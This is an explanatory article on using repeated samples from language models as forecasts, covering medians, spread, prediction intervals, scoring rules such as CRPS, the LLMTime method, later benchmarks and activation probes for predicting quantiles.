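# Repeated sampling from a language model: using the median as a forecast and the spread as a measure of uncertainty

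## How a set of samples becomes a forecast and an interval

To forecast by repeated sampling, a user asks a language model the same question many times and combines the answers, which usually differ. Ten requests for a shop's sales next month may return ten numbers, most of them close together and one far off. The user takes the median as the forecast and the spread of the numbers as a measure of its uncertainty. Researchers have tried this on series of numbers, estimates of unknown quantities and the probabilities of future events.

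The method is appealing because the user only has to ask the model the same question repeatedly, without training anything or seeing inside the model. It therefore works with commercial services that return only text. Weather services do something similar when they run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and estimate the chance of rain from the share of runs in which it rains.

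A weather simulation contains physics that ties the spread of its runs to the range of possible weather, but nothing comparable ties the spread of a language model's answers to the range of possible sales next month. A model that gives the same answer, 40, all ten times is consistent but may still be wrong. The open question about the method is therefore whether the spread measures uncertainty about the world or only the model's inconsistency.

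A draw is one answer to a fixed question, and a sample is a set of draws. The spread of a sample is how much its draws differ. Variance, standard deviation and the distance between two quantiles all measure spread. A quantile is the value with a given share of the draws at or below it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why runs of AI systems differ, give the conversion as

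p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. In their worked example four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%. At 2 it falls to 45%, and the least likely token climbs to 8%.

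Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next scores, so small differences between draws grow. A draw that opens with "sales have risen three years running" can end at a different figure from one that opens with "last month was unusually strong".

The spread is of little use as a measure of uncertainty unless the temperature is reported with it, because changing the temperature widens or narrows the spread even when the evidence and the model stay the same. Many services also discard all but the most probable tokens before the random choice, which removes rare answers that would have appeared in the tails.

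A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open model, and produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

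The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, affects the order of the sums. The resulting rounding differences are enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

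The fix reduces speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single request for exact repeatability cut the throughput of an eleven-request batch by 56%. Serving software has still begun to adopt the fix, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably shifts token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changes those near 0 or 1. For forecasting, this effect is probably small compared with the random choice of tokens. But a few differing answers at temperature 0 are a poor guide to uncertainty, since they partly reflect how busy the server was.

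Models that search the web before answering add another source of variation, which Hydari and Iqbal keep separate from token choice because no setting can keep a web page from changing. The model may read different articles on two draws, or the same article before and after a correction. This is arguably the most useful kind of variation, since draws based on different evidence can reveal that the evidence conflicts. It also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because draws from Monday and Friday may not be answers to the same question.

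### From raw answers to a median and quantiles

Every sample uses the same prompt, word for word, which names the quantity, its unit and its date. The model version, the settings and preferably the host should also stay the same. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, 90 times on the same small test through each of two companies' services. Its average score was 0.833 on one and 0.840 on the other, a small gap but more than chance would readily explain.

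The user then sends the prompt n times, each time in a new conversation so that no reply can copy an earlier one, and extracts a number from each reply. Some replies give a range, some use millions instead of thousands, and some are refusals. The user should decide how to handle such cases before looking at the numbers, and should report how many replies were discarded, because a model may well refuse most often on the questions that are hardest for it.

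Suppose the ten sales figures, in thousands and in order, are 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 108 and 160. Because the number of draws is even, the median is the midpoint of the two middle figures, 101 and 102, which is 101.5.

| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle half of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten draws | 101.5 | 107.1 | 18.9 | 99 to 104 |
| Without the 160 | 101 | 101.2 | 3.6 | 99 to 103 |

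One stray draw in ten moves the mean by six and multiplies the standard deviation by five, so the variance, its square, rises from about 13 to 357. The median and the middle half of the draws barely change. If the stray figure were 1,600, the mean would be 251 but the median would still be 101.5. At least half of the draws would have to be stray before the median could be arbitrarily far off.

Ignoring the 160 helps if it was an arithmetic slip, but it discards information if the 160 reflects a scenario the other nine draws missed, such as a rival shop closing. The only way to find out is to read the reply.

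*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a more formal argument for the median. It starts from the forecaster's predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities the forecaster gives to every possible value of the outcome. The best single number is the one with the lowest expected error under that distribution, so it depends on how error is measured. Squared error leads to the mean and absolute error to the median. The median minimizes absolute error because, if more draws lie above a guess than below it, raising the guess a little shortens more distances than it lengthens, so the total keeps falling until the two sides balance. In the example, the average distance to the ten draws is 8.3 from the median and 10.8 from the mean.

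A request for a single number should therefore specify which summary to report, such as the mean or the median. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) makes this point about forecasts in general. A prompt that asks for a "best estimate" leaves the choice open. The choice hardly matters for bread sales, but for hurricane losses, where a few possible outcomes are enormous, the mean can be several times the median.

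The formal argument that the median minimises expected absolute error assumes that the outcome follows the same distribution as the draws. If the ten figures are instead attempts at a best guess, their median is only the number closest, on average, to the model's other guesses. The better reason to use it then is that stray answers have little effect on it.

With an odd number of draws, the median also doesn't depend on the scale. The same draw is in the middle whether the user works with the raw numbers, their logarithms or, for probabilities, their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), which stretches out the values near 0 and 1), because all of these keep the draws in the same order. The mean generally does depend on the scale. With an even number of draws, the median can too. For example, if the two middle probabilities are 2% and 10%, the midpoint is 6% on the ordinary scale and about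 4.5% on the log-odds scale. Taking eleven draws instead of ten avoids this discrepancy.

Other quantiles come from the same sorted list. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) use the standard rule, which defines the quantile at level q as the smallest draw with at least a share q of all the draws at or below it. In the example, the 10% quantile is 96 and the 90% quantile is 108. They warn that extreme quantiles need large samples. The chance that at least one of ten draws will land in the lowest 1% of the model's answers is under 10%, and it takes 69 draws to raise that chance to 50%.

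### What more draws buy

If n samples from a model are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the next draw falls within their range is exactly (n−1)/(n+1), whatever the distribution's shape. This is because the new draw is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the sorted list, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains. It is therefore the lowest with probability 1/(n+1) and the highest with the same probability, and otherwise it falls within the range.

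| Draws | Chance that a further draw falls between the lowest and the highest |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |
| 199 | 99% |

Going from 5 draws to 20 increases the range's coverage a lot, while going from 39 to 199 increases it by four percentage points. The range also widens as n grows, because more draws reach further into the tails. Ranges from 5 and 20 draws are therefore not comparable as measures of uncertainty, even for the same model and question.

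*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) gives the general rule that the interval from the r-th to the s-th of n sorted draws contains a new draw with probability (s−r)/(n+1). The 10% and 90% quantiles of the ten sales figures, 96 and 108, are the first and ninth sorted draws, so the interval between them contains a new draw with probability 8/11, or 73%, rather than 80%. Intervals taken this way from small samples are too narrow even as descriptions of the model's own draws.

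The result is exact for continuous distributions. Language models often produce round numbers and repeat earlier answers, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that ties turn the equality into an inequality. If the interval includes its end points, the formula then gives the minimum probability that a new draw lands inside it. The independence assumption is more likely to fail. Ten draws that all use the same batch of search results can agree with each other far more closely than with a draw that uses a new search. The formula also doesn't show how far outside the range a new draw might land.

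These probabilities apply to the model's next answer. The 82% for ten draws is not the probability that actual sales will fall between 96 and 160, because the sales figure is not a draw from the model.

The spread of the draws describes how much the model's answers vary. Taking more draws gives a more precise estimate of the spread but does not make it smaller.

The sampling error of the median describes how far the median of this sample may lie from the median of an endless supply of draws, and this does shrink. For draws that follow a bell curve it is about 1.25 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of n. With the nine well-behaved sales figures that is 1.5, and with 900 such figures it would be 0.15. (The mean would do slightly better on such tidy data. The median needs about 57% more draws to match it, which is the price of its resistance to strays.)

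The third is uncertainty about the outcome. Sales depend on the weather, on competitors and on whether the delivery van breaks down, and drawing a thousand samples instead of ten gives the user no more information about any of these.

In the original ten figures, the interval from the second-lowest draw to the second-highest, 98 to 108, has about a 98% probability of containing the model's long-run median but a 64% probability of containing its next answer. The draws alone can't supply a probability for the sales figure, because their spread doesn't reflect an error they all share. Blackwell and colleagues similarly distinguish a confidence interval for an underlying average from a prediction interval for future observations, which is always wider. But their future observations are further runs of the model, so even the prediction interval does not give a range for the real-world outcome.

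### Possible outcomes and best guesses

What the spread can mean depends mainly on whether each draw is a sampled outcome or a sampled estimate. A sampled outcome is one possible value of the quantity being forecast, such as a possible figure for next month's sales. A sampled estimate is the model's single best number or probability, which already summarizes everything that might happen.

Sampled outcomes and sampled estimates can have different spreads, even for the same event. Suppose a model can simulate a fair coin accurately and knows its odds. If a user asks it a hundred times to simulate one toss, about fifty of the sampled outcomes will be heads and fifty tails, which is the largest spread possible for an event with two results. If the user instead asks a hundred times for the probability of heads, every sampled estimate will be 0.50. The estimates have no spread, although the toss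 is just as uncertain. A user who took the lack of spread for confidence about how the coin will land would be badly wrong, even though the model made no mistake.

Samples can also vary widely when the answer is well established. A model may give ten different lengths for a river that geographers measured long ago, and the spread then reflects only the model's uncertainty about the length.

When the samples are possible outcomes, their spread can at least in principle be read as uncertainty. Tong and Wang (2025), in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation*, build a forecaster for electricity prices on this idea. It takes the past values of a series and generates possible future values, and is meant to draw them from the distribution that the real future values have given that past. If it does, the quantiles of its draws give intervals with the stated coverage.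 But Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that bands built from such draws reflect the model's internal uncertainty and carry no guarantee for real data unless the model is perfectly specified, which no general-purpose forecasting model is. They advise checking the bands against data that the model has not seen.

Sampled estimates need more care because their spread leaves out some of the uncertainty. For probabilities, we can calculate how much. Suppose half of the draws put an event at 30% and half at 70%, and each figure is equally likely to be right. The combined forecast is 50%. If we code the outcome as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, its variance is 0.25. Disagreement between the draws accounts for 0.04 of that. The other 0.21 is the uncertainty within each estimate (0.3 × 0.7), which cannot be found by comparing the estimates. The spread therefore captures only about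 a sixth of the uncertainty even when the draws disagree this much, and it captures none in the coin example.

Estimating a probability by sampling can take hundreds of draws. Ten simulated tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, and ten simulations of an event with a 1% chance will usually not include it. The user can avoid these draws if the model can state the probability directly.

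The wording of a prompt does not always determine whether the model gives its best guess or simulates a possible outcome. "What will sales be next month?" could produce either. If the ten figures in the example are best guesses, the range from 96 to 108 shows how much the guess varies between samples, and actual sales of 70 would not be very surprising. Asking the model to simulate an outcome does not guarantee realistic variation either, since a model asked to toss a coin may return heads more often than tails.

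### How to grade the result

We can only tell whether the spread measures uncertainty well by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Calibration is necessary but not very demanding. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

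The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside them. If a model gives 90% intervals for twenty quantities and thirteen of the true values fall inside, its coverage is 65% and its intervals are too narrow. A user with a record of past outcomes can widen later intervals to compensate. Coverage alone can mislead, because an interval from zero to infinity contains every positive value. *An overview of time series point and interval forecasting* (Arslan, Dağıdır and Işlak, 2023) therefore combines coverage with the Winkler score, which penalizes wide intervals and those that miss the true value.

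The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Because the score is a squared error, the mean of the draws is a better choice than their median under Gneiting's pairing. A user who still takes the median is assuming that stray answers would distort the mean enough to outweigh this advantage.

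The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole predictive distribution against one outcome. Lower is again better. For n draws x(1), …, x(n) and an outcome y it is

CRPS = (1/n) Σ |x(i) − y| − (1/(2n²)) Σ Σ |x(i) − x(j)|

The score is the mean distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between the draws. The first part penalises draws far from the outcome. The second reduces the penalty when the draws are spread out, so a forecaster who expressed uncertainty is penalised less for a miss. Three small samples, all with a median of 100, illustrate this.

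| Draws | CRPS if the outcome is 102 | CRPS if the outcome is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 96, 100, 104 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

For the middle row and an outcome of 102, the distances to the outcome are 6, 2 and 2, with a mean of 3.33. The mean distance between draws, over all nine ordered pairs, is 3.56. Subtracting half of that, 1.78, from 3.33 gives a CRPS of 1.56. The wide sample does worst when the outcome is close to 100 and best when it is far away. When the draws are identical, the mean distance between them is zero, so their CRPS is the absolute error of the single number.

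Three of the nine pairs match a draw with itself, at a distance of zero, which makes a small sample look tighter than the distribution it came from. Some software leaves those pairs out and divides by n(n−1) instead of n². Scores from the two versions are not comparable when n is small.

CRPS makes sense only for sampled outcomes. Suppose heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, and the coin comes up heads. Ten simulated tosses, five of each, have a mean distance of 0.5 from the outcome and a mean distance of 0.5 from each other, so their CRPS is 0.25, the same as the Brier score of a 50% forecast. Ten sampled estimates of 0.50 have a CRPS of 0.5, which is twice as bad even though they reflect the same knowledge of the coin, because each 0.50 counts as a prediction that the coin will land halfway between heads and tails.

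## LLMTime: twenty continuations of a series of numbers

If a shop's monthly sales are written as text, separated by commas, a language model can continue the series. Each continuation it samples is one possible future, so the spread of the continuations can, at least in principle, describe uncertainty about sales.

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a forecasting method called LLMTime. The user draws about 20 continuations, takes the median at each future time step as the forecast, and uses the quantiles to measure uncertainty. "Zero-shot" means that the model forecasts a series without first being trained on it. The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2, which were trained to predict text, without any special training in forecasting.

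### Writing a series as digits

GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can produce an entirely different split. A regular series can therefore become an irregular string of tokens. To prevent this, LLMTime puts spaces between digits so that GPT-3 treats each digit as its own token. It separates time steps with commas. LLaMA-2 already gives every digit its own token, so the added spaces only lengthened the text, and the forecasts got worse.

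Long numbers also use up tokens, so LLMTime rescales the series. It divides every value by a number near the top of the series' range, such as the 90% quantile, keeps a fixed number of decimals and drops the decimal point. Suppose past sales, in thousands, include 60, 90, 120 and 132, and the divisor is 120. The rescaled values are 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.10, and GPT-3 receives "5 0 , 7 5 , 1 0 0 , 1 1 0". The divisor is smaller than the maximum so that the text contains a few examples of a value growing from two digits to three. These examples allow the model to continue the series to values higher than any in the history, and dividing by the maximum would leave hardly any of them.

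For GPT-3 on one of the test collections, Gruver and colleagues chose the rescaling settings separately for each series. They hid the last stretch of known values and kept the settings under which the model gave that stretch the highest probability. The method therefore involves some fitting, even though the model's weights never change.

An older method, PromptCast, puts the numbers into a question about the next values. LLMTime did much better than PromptCast with both GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. The comparison doesn't show why, because the methods differ in more than one way. LLMTime has the model continue the series instead of answering a question about it, and an answer may be a best guess. LLMTime also spaces the digits and rescales the numbers, which PromptCast doesn't do.

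### From digits to a distribution over numbers

Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate of the model's distribution. If a service provides token probabilities, the user can compute the distribution directly, because the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it.

Suppose the next value lies between 0 and 1, and the model gives a probability of 60% to a first decimal of 4 and then 50% to a second decimal of 7. The probability of 0.47 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With two decimals, 0.47 stands for every value from 0.47 up to 0.48, an interval 0.01 wide. LLMTime spreads the 0.3 evenly over that interval, which gives a density of 0.3/0.01 = 30. With n decimals the rule is

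density = 10ⁿ × p(first digit) × p(second digit | first) × … × p(last digit | all earlier digits)

Dividing by the number that rescaled the series converts this into a density in the original units.

Each extra digit divides every interval into ten, so a few digits are enough to describe a fine-grained distribution of any shape. If the shop will either keep its largest customer or lose it, the model can give most of the probability for the first digit to 8 and 2, and almost none to 5. A bell curve fitted to the same two possibilities would peak near 5, where sales are very unlikely to be.

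The density also allows forecasts to be scored by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. Lower scores are better. A density of 30 scores −3.4 and a density of 0.5 scores 0.7. The score rises without limit as the density approaches zero, so one confident but wrong forecast can ruin an otherwise good average.

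### What the median at each step leaves out

Three continuations of a three-month series might be (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Each month has one 10 and two 0s, so the median forecast is (0, 0, 0), even though every continuation peaks at 10 and totals 10. The mean forecast, (3.3, 3.3, 3.3), gets the total right because the monthly means sum to the mean total, but its peak is only a third of the peak in each continuation.

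A user who wants to forecast the peak should find the peak of each continuation, then take the median of those peaks, which here is 10. The same method works for totals and for the date when stock runs out.

Adding the quantiles for each month doesn't recover the lost information. The continuations (10, 10, 10), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) also have one 10 and two 0s in every month, so their monthly medians and quantiles match those of the first set. But only one of these three continuations ever reaches 10, and the totals are 30, 0 and 0. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that distributions for separate time steps do not determine the probability of an event that depends on several steps together.

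Uncertainty bands have the same weakness. A band may contain 80% of the continuations in each month but very few of them for a whole year. If continuations left the band independently in different months, only 0.8¹², or about 7%, would stay inside it for all twelve. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to build a band for the whole path. For each continuation, the user finds its largest distance from the median in any month, measured in units of that month's spread. The user then widens the band until it covers that distance for, say, 90% of the continuations.

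The line through the monthly medians also looks smoother than any real future, because ups and downs that come at different times in different continuations cancel out. Someone who plans staffing from that line will expect less variation from month to month than any of the 20 continuations shows.

To make forecasting faster, some developers have stopped sampling whole paths. Chronos, a forecasting model trained on many series, originally sampled paths as LLMTime does. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, instead output quantiles for each step. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the developers report better accuracy and much faster forecasts, but answering a question about a weekly total now requires an assumption about how one day's value depends on another's.

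### The tests of 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on three collections that forecasting researchers commonly use. They took eight real series from Darts, including monthly counts of airline passengers, and hid the last fifth of each. They also used 19 datasets from the much larger Monash archive that were small enough to be affordable, and five from the Informer collection, with series such as electricity use and road traffic. They compared LLMTime with methods including ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and several neural networks trained on the data.

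For absolute error, LLMTime used the median of 20 draws at each step, which is the right summary for that score. It came first or second when results were averaged over each collection, but within the Informer data it was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others.

The paper also scored the whole distribution on Darts, using likelihood and CRPS. LLMTime beat every rival in the combined results and on almost every individual series. These scores are more informative about the spread than absolute errors are, because they penalize a sample that is too narrow or too wide. But they also depend on the distribution's position, so we can't tell from a good CRPS whether the bands from the 10% to the 90% quantile contained about 80% of the true values.

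A language model may have seen these public datasets during training, in which case it could repeat memorized values instead of forecasting. Gruver and colleagues therefore added three series from after September 2021, when GPT-3's training data ended: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC and electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 matched or beat the other methods on all three. Three series is a small sample, but the results make it unlikely that memorization alone explains GPT-3's accuracy.

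The researchers' explanation is that language models tend to produce simple and repetitive continuations. A model that tends to repeat itself will reproduce a seasonal pattern, and one that can add will extend a trend. GPT-3 did worse on series that combined the two.

### Language models and purpose-built forecasters since then

LLMTime did worse in later comparisons. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a retest in which Cao and Wang ran LLMTime on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, another OpenAI model. ARIMA had a lower squared error on every dataset. LLMTime's was four times as large on the airline passengers and almost twenty times as large on a set of economic series. Squared error favours the mean over the median, which may have put LLMTime at some disadvantage, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

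In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025) compared LLMTime with eight models trained on each dataset. LLMTime had the largest squared error on five of the ten datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a newer language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the lowest squared error on five datasets in the same test and tied for the lowest on a sixth. It received the dates and a description of the data along with the numbers. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of three runs per setting and graded only point forecasts.

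Purpose-built forecasters now include time series foundation models, which are networks that developers train on a huge mixture of series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. Rankings of these models usually use GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks. *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that the model of that name outperformed the previous leaders on this benchmark. A review, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), reports that three foundation models had lower errors on the same benchmark than all the older statistical methods and neural networks in its comparison.

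Those rankings do not compare the foundation models with general language models. Gopali and colleagues made that comparison on sensor data from a water treatment plant, and Google's foundation model TimesFM beat OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used only one dataset, though, and both language models were small and cheap.

Stronger language models came out ahead in October 2026 on *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives a model the history of a quantity and of the factors that drive it, and the model must predict what will happen when those factors change again in a stated way. Skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

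| Model | Type | Skill of the median forecast | Skill of the quantile forecast | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | language model | 72.5% | none given | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 70.0% | none given | 355 |
| t0-gamma | foundation model | 58.4% | 64.5% | 0.04 |
| TimesFM-3 | foundation model | 54.5% | 61.6% | 0.4 |

Claude's skill was 85% when the driving factors repeated values from the history, and 50% when they moved outside the historical range. Claude lost its lead when five factors moved outside that range at once, with a skill of 19% compared with 27% for t0-gamma.

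WhatIf-Bench asked the language models directly for the median, rather than sampling them repeatedly as LLMTime did. Ashok and colleagues requested only the median because requests for many quantiles produced overlong and badly formatted answers. The results therefore show that a current language model can give a good central forecast in one attempt, but they don't test the spread. Processing time is one obstacle to testing it, since 20 draws from Claude at 270 seconds each would take 90 minutes per series, although a user could run them in parallel.

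### Adding a sentence about the series

Someone forecasting a shop's sales may know that a rival is about to close. They can tell a language model this in a sentence, but would have to turn it into a number before a purely numerical model could use it.

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, studied how such a sentence changes sampled predictions. They gave Llama-3-70B the same two invented data points with different descriptions and drew 50 samples for each. When the text described daily temperatures in Montreal in January, about half of the distribution moved below zero. When it described a share price that falls to zero on day 30, the sampled prices fell to zero on that day. For monthly rainfall in San Diego, the samples followed the real seasonal pattern, but the median stayed too close to the two invented points.

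Their evidence on calibration comes from series without text. They compared Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a smooth curve with a bell-shaped distribution around it. The language model had the better likelihood on 10 of 12 artificial curves, and its median had an equal or smaller absolute error on 8.

The cases where those two measures disagree are the most useful for understanding what the spread means. On an S-shaped curve, the language model's median was further from the truth than the Gaussian process's, with an average error of 0.51 against 0.37, but its likelihood was clearly better, evidently because its distribution left more room for error. Requeima and colleagues call the uncertainty "well-calibrated", which is a strong claim to base on a likelihood score. The Gaussian process also used the same general-purpose kind of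 smooth curve for every series, and a version chosen to suit each one might have been harder to beat.

Requeima and colleagues also compared the median of their samples with another team's single prediction on 100 small prediction problems, using the same model, Llama-2-7B. The median had a smaller error in 78 cases, and its average error was 0.84, compared with 3.14 for the single prediction. Some of this gain comes from the order of the data, because they also put the most relevant data points nearest the end of the prompt, which had a large effect in their other experiments.

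The method can draw each future value separately, or draw the values in sequence so that each depends on those before it. Drawing in sequence gave better likelihoods, and only this option produces real continuations, from which a user can compute a peak or a total.

*Context is Key* (2024) tests how much of a language model's advantage comes from text, using 71 forecasting tasks that come with written background. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) describes it as the only benchmark on which accurate forecasts are impossible without the text. *Context is Key* found the best results with large language models, but they no longer dominated the numerical forecasters when the researchers removed the text.

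### Base models and chat models

GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, but it had a considerably worse CRPS on the Darts series in the LLMTime tests. Chat versions of LLaMA-2 also had markedly larger errors than the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Gruver and colleagues suspected that the cause was post-training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had already reported that post-training harmed GPT-4's calibration on exam-style questions.

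The suspicion is hard to confirm for GPT-4 because much else differed. Putting spaces between digits did not produce single-digit tokens in GPT-4, so the researchers encoded its numbers differently. They had used likelihoods to tune GPT-3's rescaling, but OpenAI's service did not provide these for GPT-4, so they used the same GPT-4 settings for every series.

They also sampled GPT-4 with a top-p of 0.8, a setting that keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80%. If five possible digits have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the last two can never appear. This narrows the sample whatever the model's training was. (It may not have mattered much. Requeima and colleagues found the performance of their open models "surprisingly insensitive" to both top-p and temperature.)

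The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 allow a fairer comparison because they split numbers into the same tokens, and the researchers used the same rescaling, temperature and top-p for both versions of the largest model. Post-training is the obvious remaining difference, and it made the forecasts worse.

However, a chat model's worse CRPS could come from overconfidence, meaning samples that are too narrow, from a worse central forecast, or from both. Suppose the draws are 96, 100 and 104 and the outcome is 110, which gives a CRPS of 8.2. Shrinking the spread to a quarter, with draws of 99, 100 and 101, raises the score to 9.6. Keeping the original spread but moving every draw 1.4 further from the outcome also raises it to 9.6.

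The format may also have hurt the chat models' forecasts. A bare string of digits resembles the text that a base model learned to continue, not a user's request. *Context is Key* supports this explanation. It found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, mostly hurt the sampling method of *LLM Processes*. It suggests that instruction tuning may help with the benchmark's other method, which asks for the entire forecast in a fixed layout. Requeima and colleagues even got their best results on American house prices from an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, with prompts that described each house in words.

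There is fair evidence that post-training can damage this way of forecasting, but much weaker evidence that it does so by narrowing the distribution of sampled numbers. The later studies report forecast errors but not how widely the samples spread. A direct test would give the base and post-trained versions of one model the same series, in the same encoding and at the same temperature, then compare how widely their samples spread and what share of the true values fell within that spread.

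### Predicting the quantiles from a model's activations

Before a language model writes anything, it converts its input into activations, long lists of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) investigated whether one could estimate the median and quantiles from these activations, without sampling, in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*.

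They used a probe, a small separate network that learns to predict something from the language model's activations while the model stays unchanged. Most experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 that writes one digit per token. The researchers gave it tens of thousands of artificial series, each with 3 to 40 values from sine waves, other curves or random noise, and drew 100 next values for each. They also recorded the activations of the last eight layers at the end of each series, 32,768 numbers per series. The probe used these activations to predict the statistics of the 100 draws.

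The draws ranged from thousandths to thousands, and a probe trained with an ordinary error measure would have mainly fitted the largest values. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split the probe into two parts, one that predicts the order of magnitude and one that predicts the value at that scale. For 347, the first part should predict "hundreds" and the second 3.47. The probe predicted the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time, even though Llama-2 determines a number's length only as it writes the digits.

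To learn quantiles, the probe needs an error measure that the right quantile minimizes. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a draw y, the pinball loss is

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, a draw 10 above the prediction gives a loss of 9, while a draw 10 below gives a loss of 1. Raising the prediction by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 for every draw above it and raises the loss by 0.1 for every draw below it. These changes balance when nine times as many draws lie below the prediction as above, which is the 90% quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, which the median minimizes. The probe learned seven quantile levels from 2.5% to 97.5%, which give the median and the 50%, 90% and 95% intervals.

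On new artificial series, the 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of Llama-2's draws, and the 95% intervals contained 95% to 96%. On about 45,000 sequences of real data from the Darts and Monash collections, the results depended on the probe's training data.

| Test series | Share of Llama-2's draws inside the probe's 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Artificial, of the kinds used in training | about 91% |
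| Real, from datasets used in training | 88.5% |
| Real, from datasets new to the probe | 82.1% |
| Real, after training on artificial series only | 67.7% |

The forecasts have errors on individual series even where the average results are good. On artificial data with values between −1 and 1, the predicted median differed from the sample median by 0.05 on average, but the predicted 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles were off by about 0.6. Some of that error comes from the sample quantiles themselves, because 100 draws give a poor estimate of an extreme quantile. Intervals that are too wide on some series and too narrow on others can still have the right coverage overall.

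The probe needs much less computation than sampling. Llama-2 needs about 70 billion arithmetic operations to write one five-digit number, while the probe needs about 0.24 billion for all seven quantiles once the activations are available. On one high-end processor, the probe produced a median in 0.034 seconds, including the time to read the series. A single draw took 1.59 seconds, 20 draws took 1.83 and 100 took 3.28. Extra draws in the same batch add little time, so most of the time saved comes from not writing digits.

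These figures don't include the preparation. The researchers needed up to ten hours to generate each artificial dataset and up to four hours to train a probe, and each language model requires its own probe. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, so it doesn't work with services that return only text. The probe predicts only the next value, so it can't be used to forecast peaks or totals, which require whole continuations.

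Piskorz and colleagues compared predictions with the true next values only on the artificial series with the smallest range. There, the median of 100 draws had a mean squared error of 0.055, about a sixth lower than the 0.067 for the single answer Llama-2 gives when it always takes the most probable token. The probe's predicted median had an error of 0.056, and its predicted mean was about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 draws.

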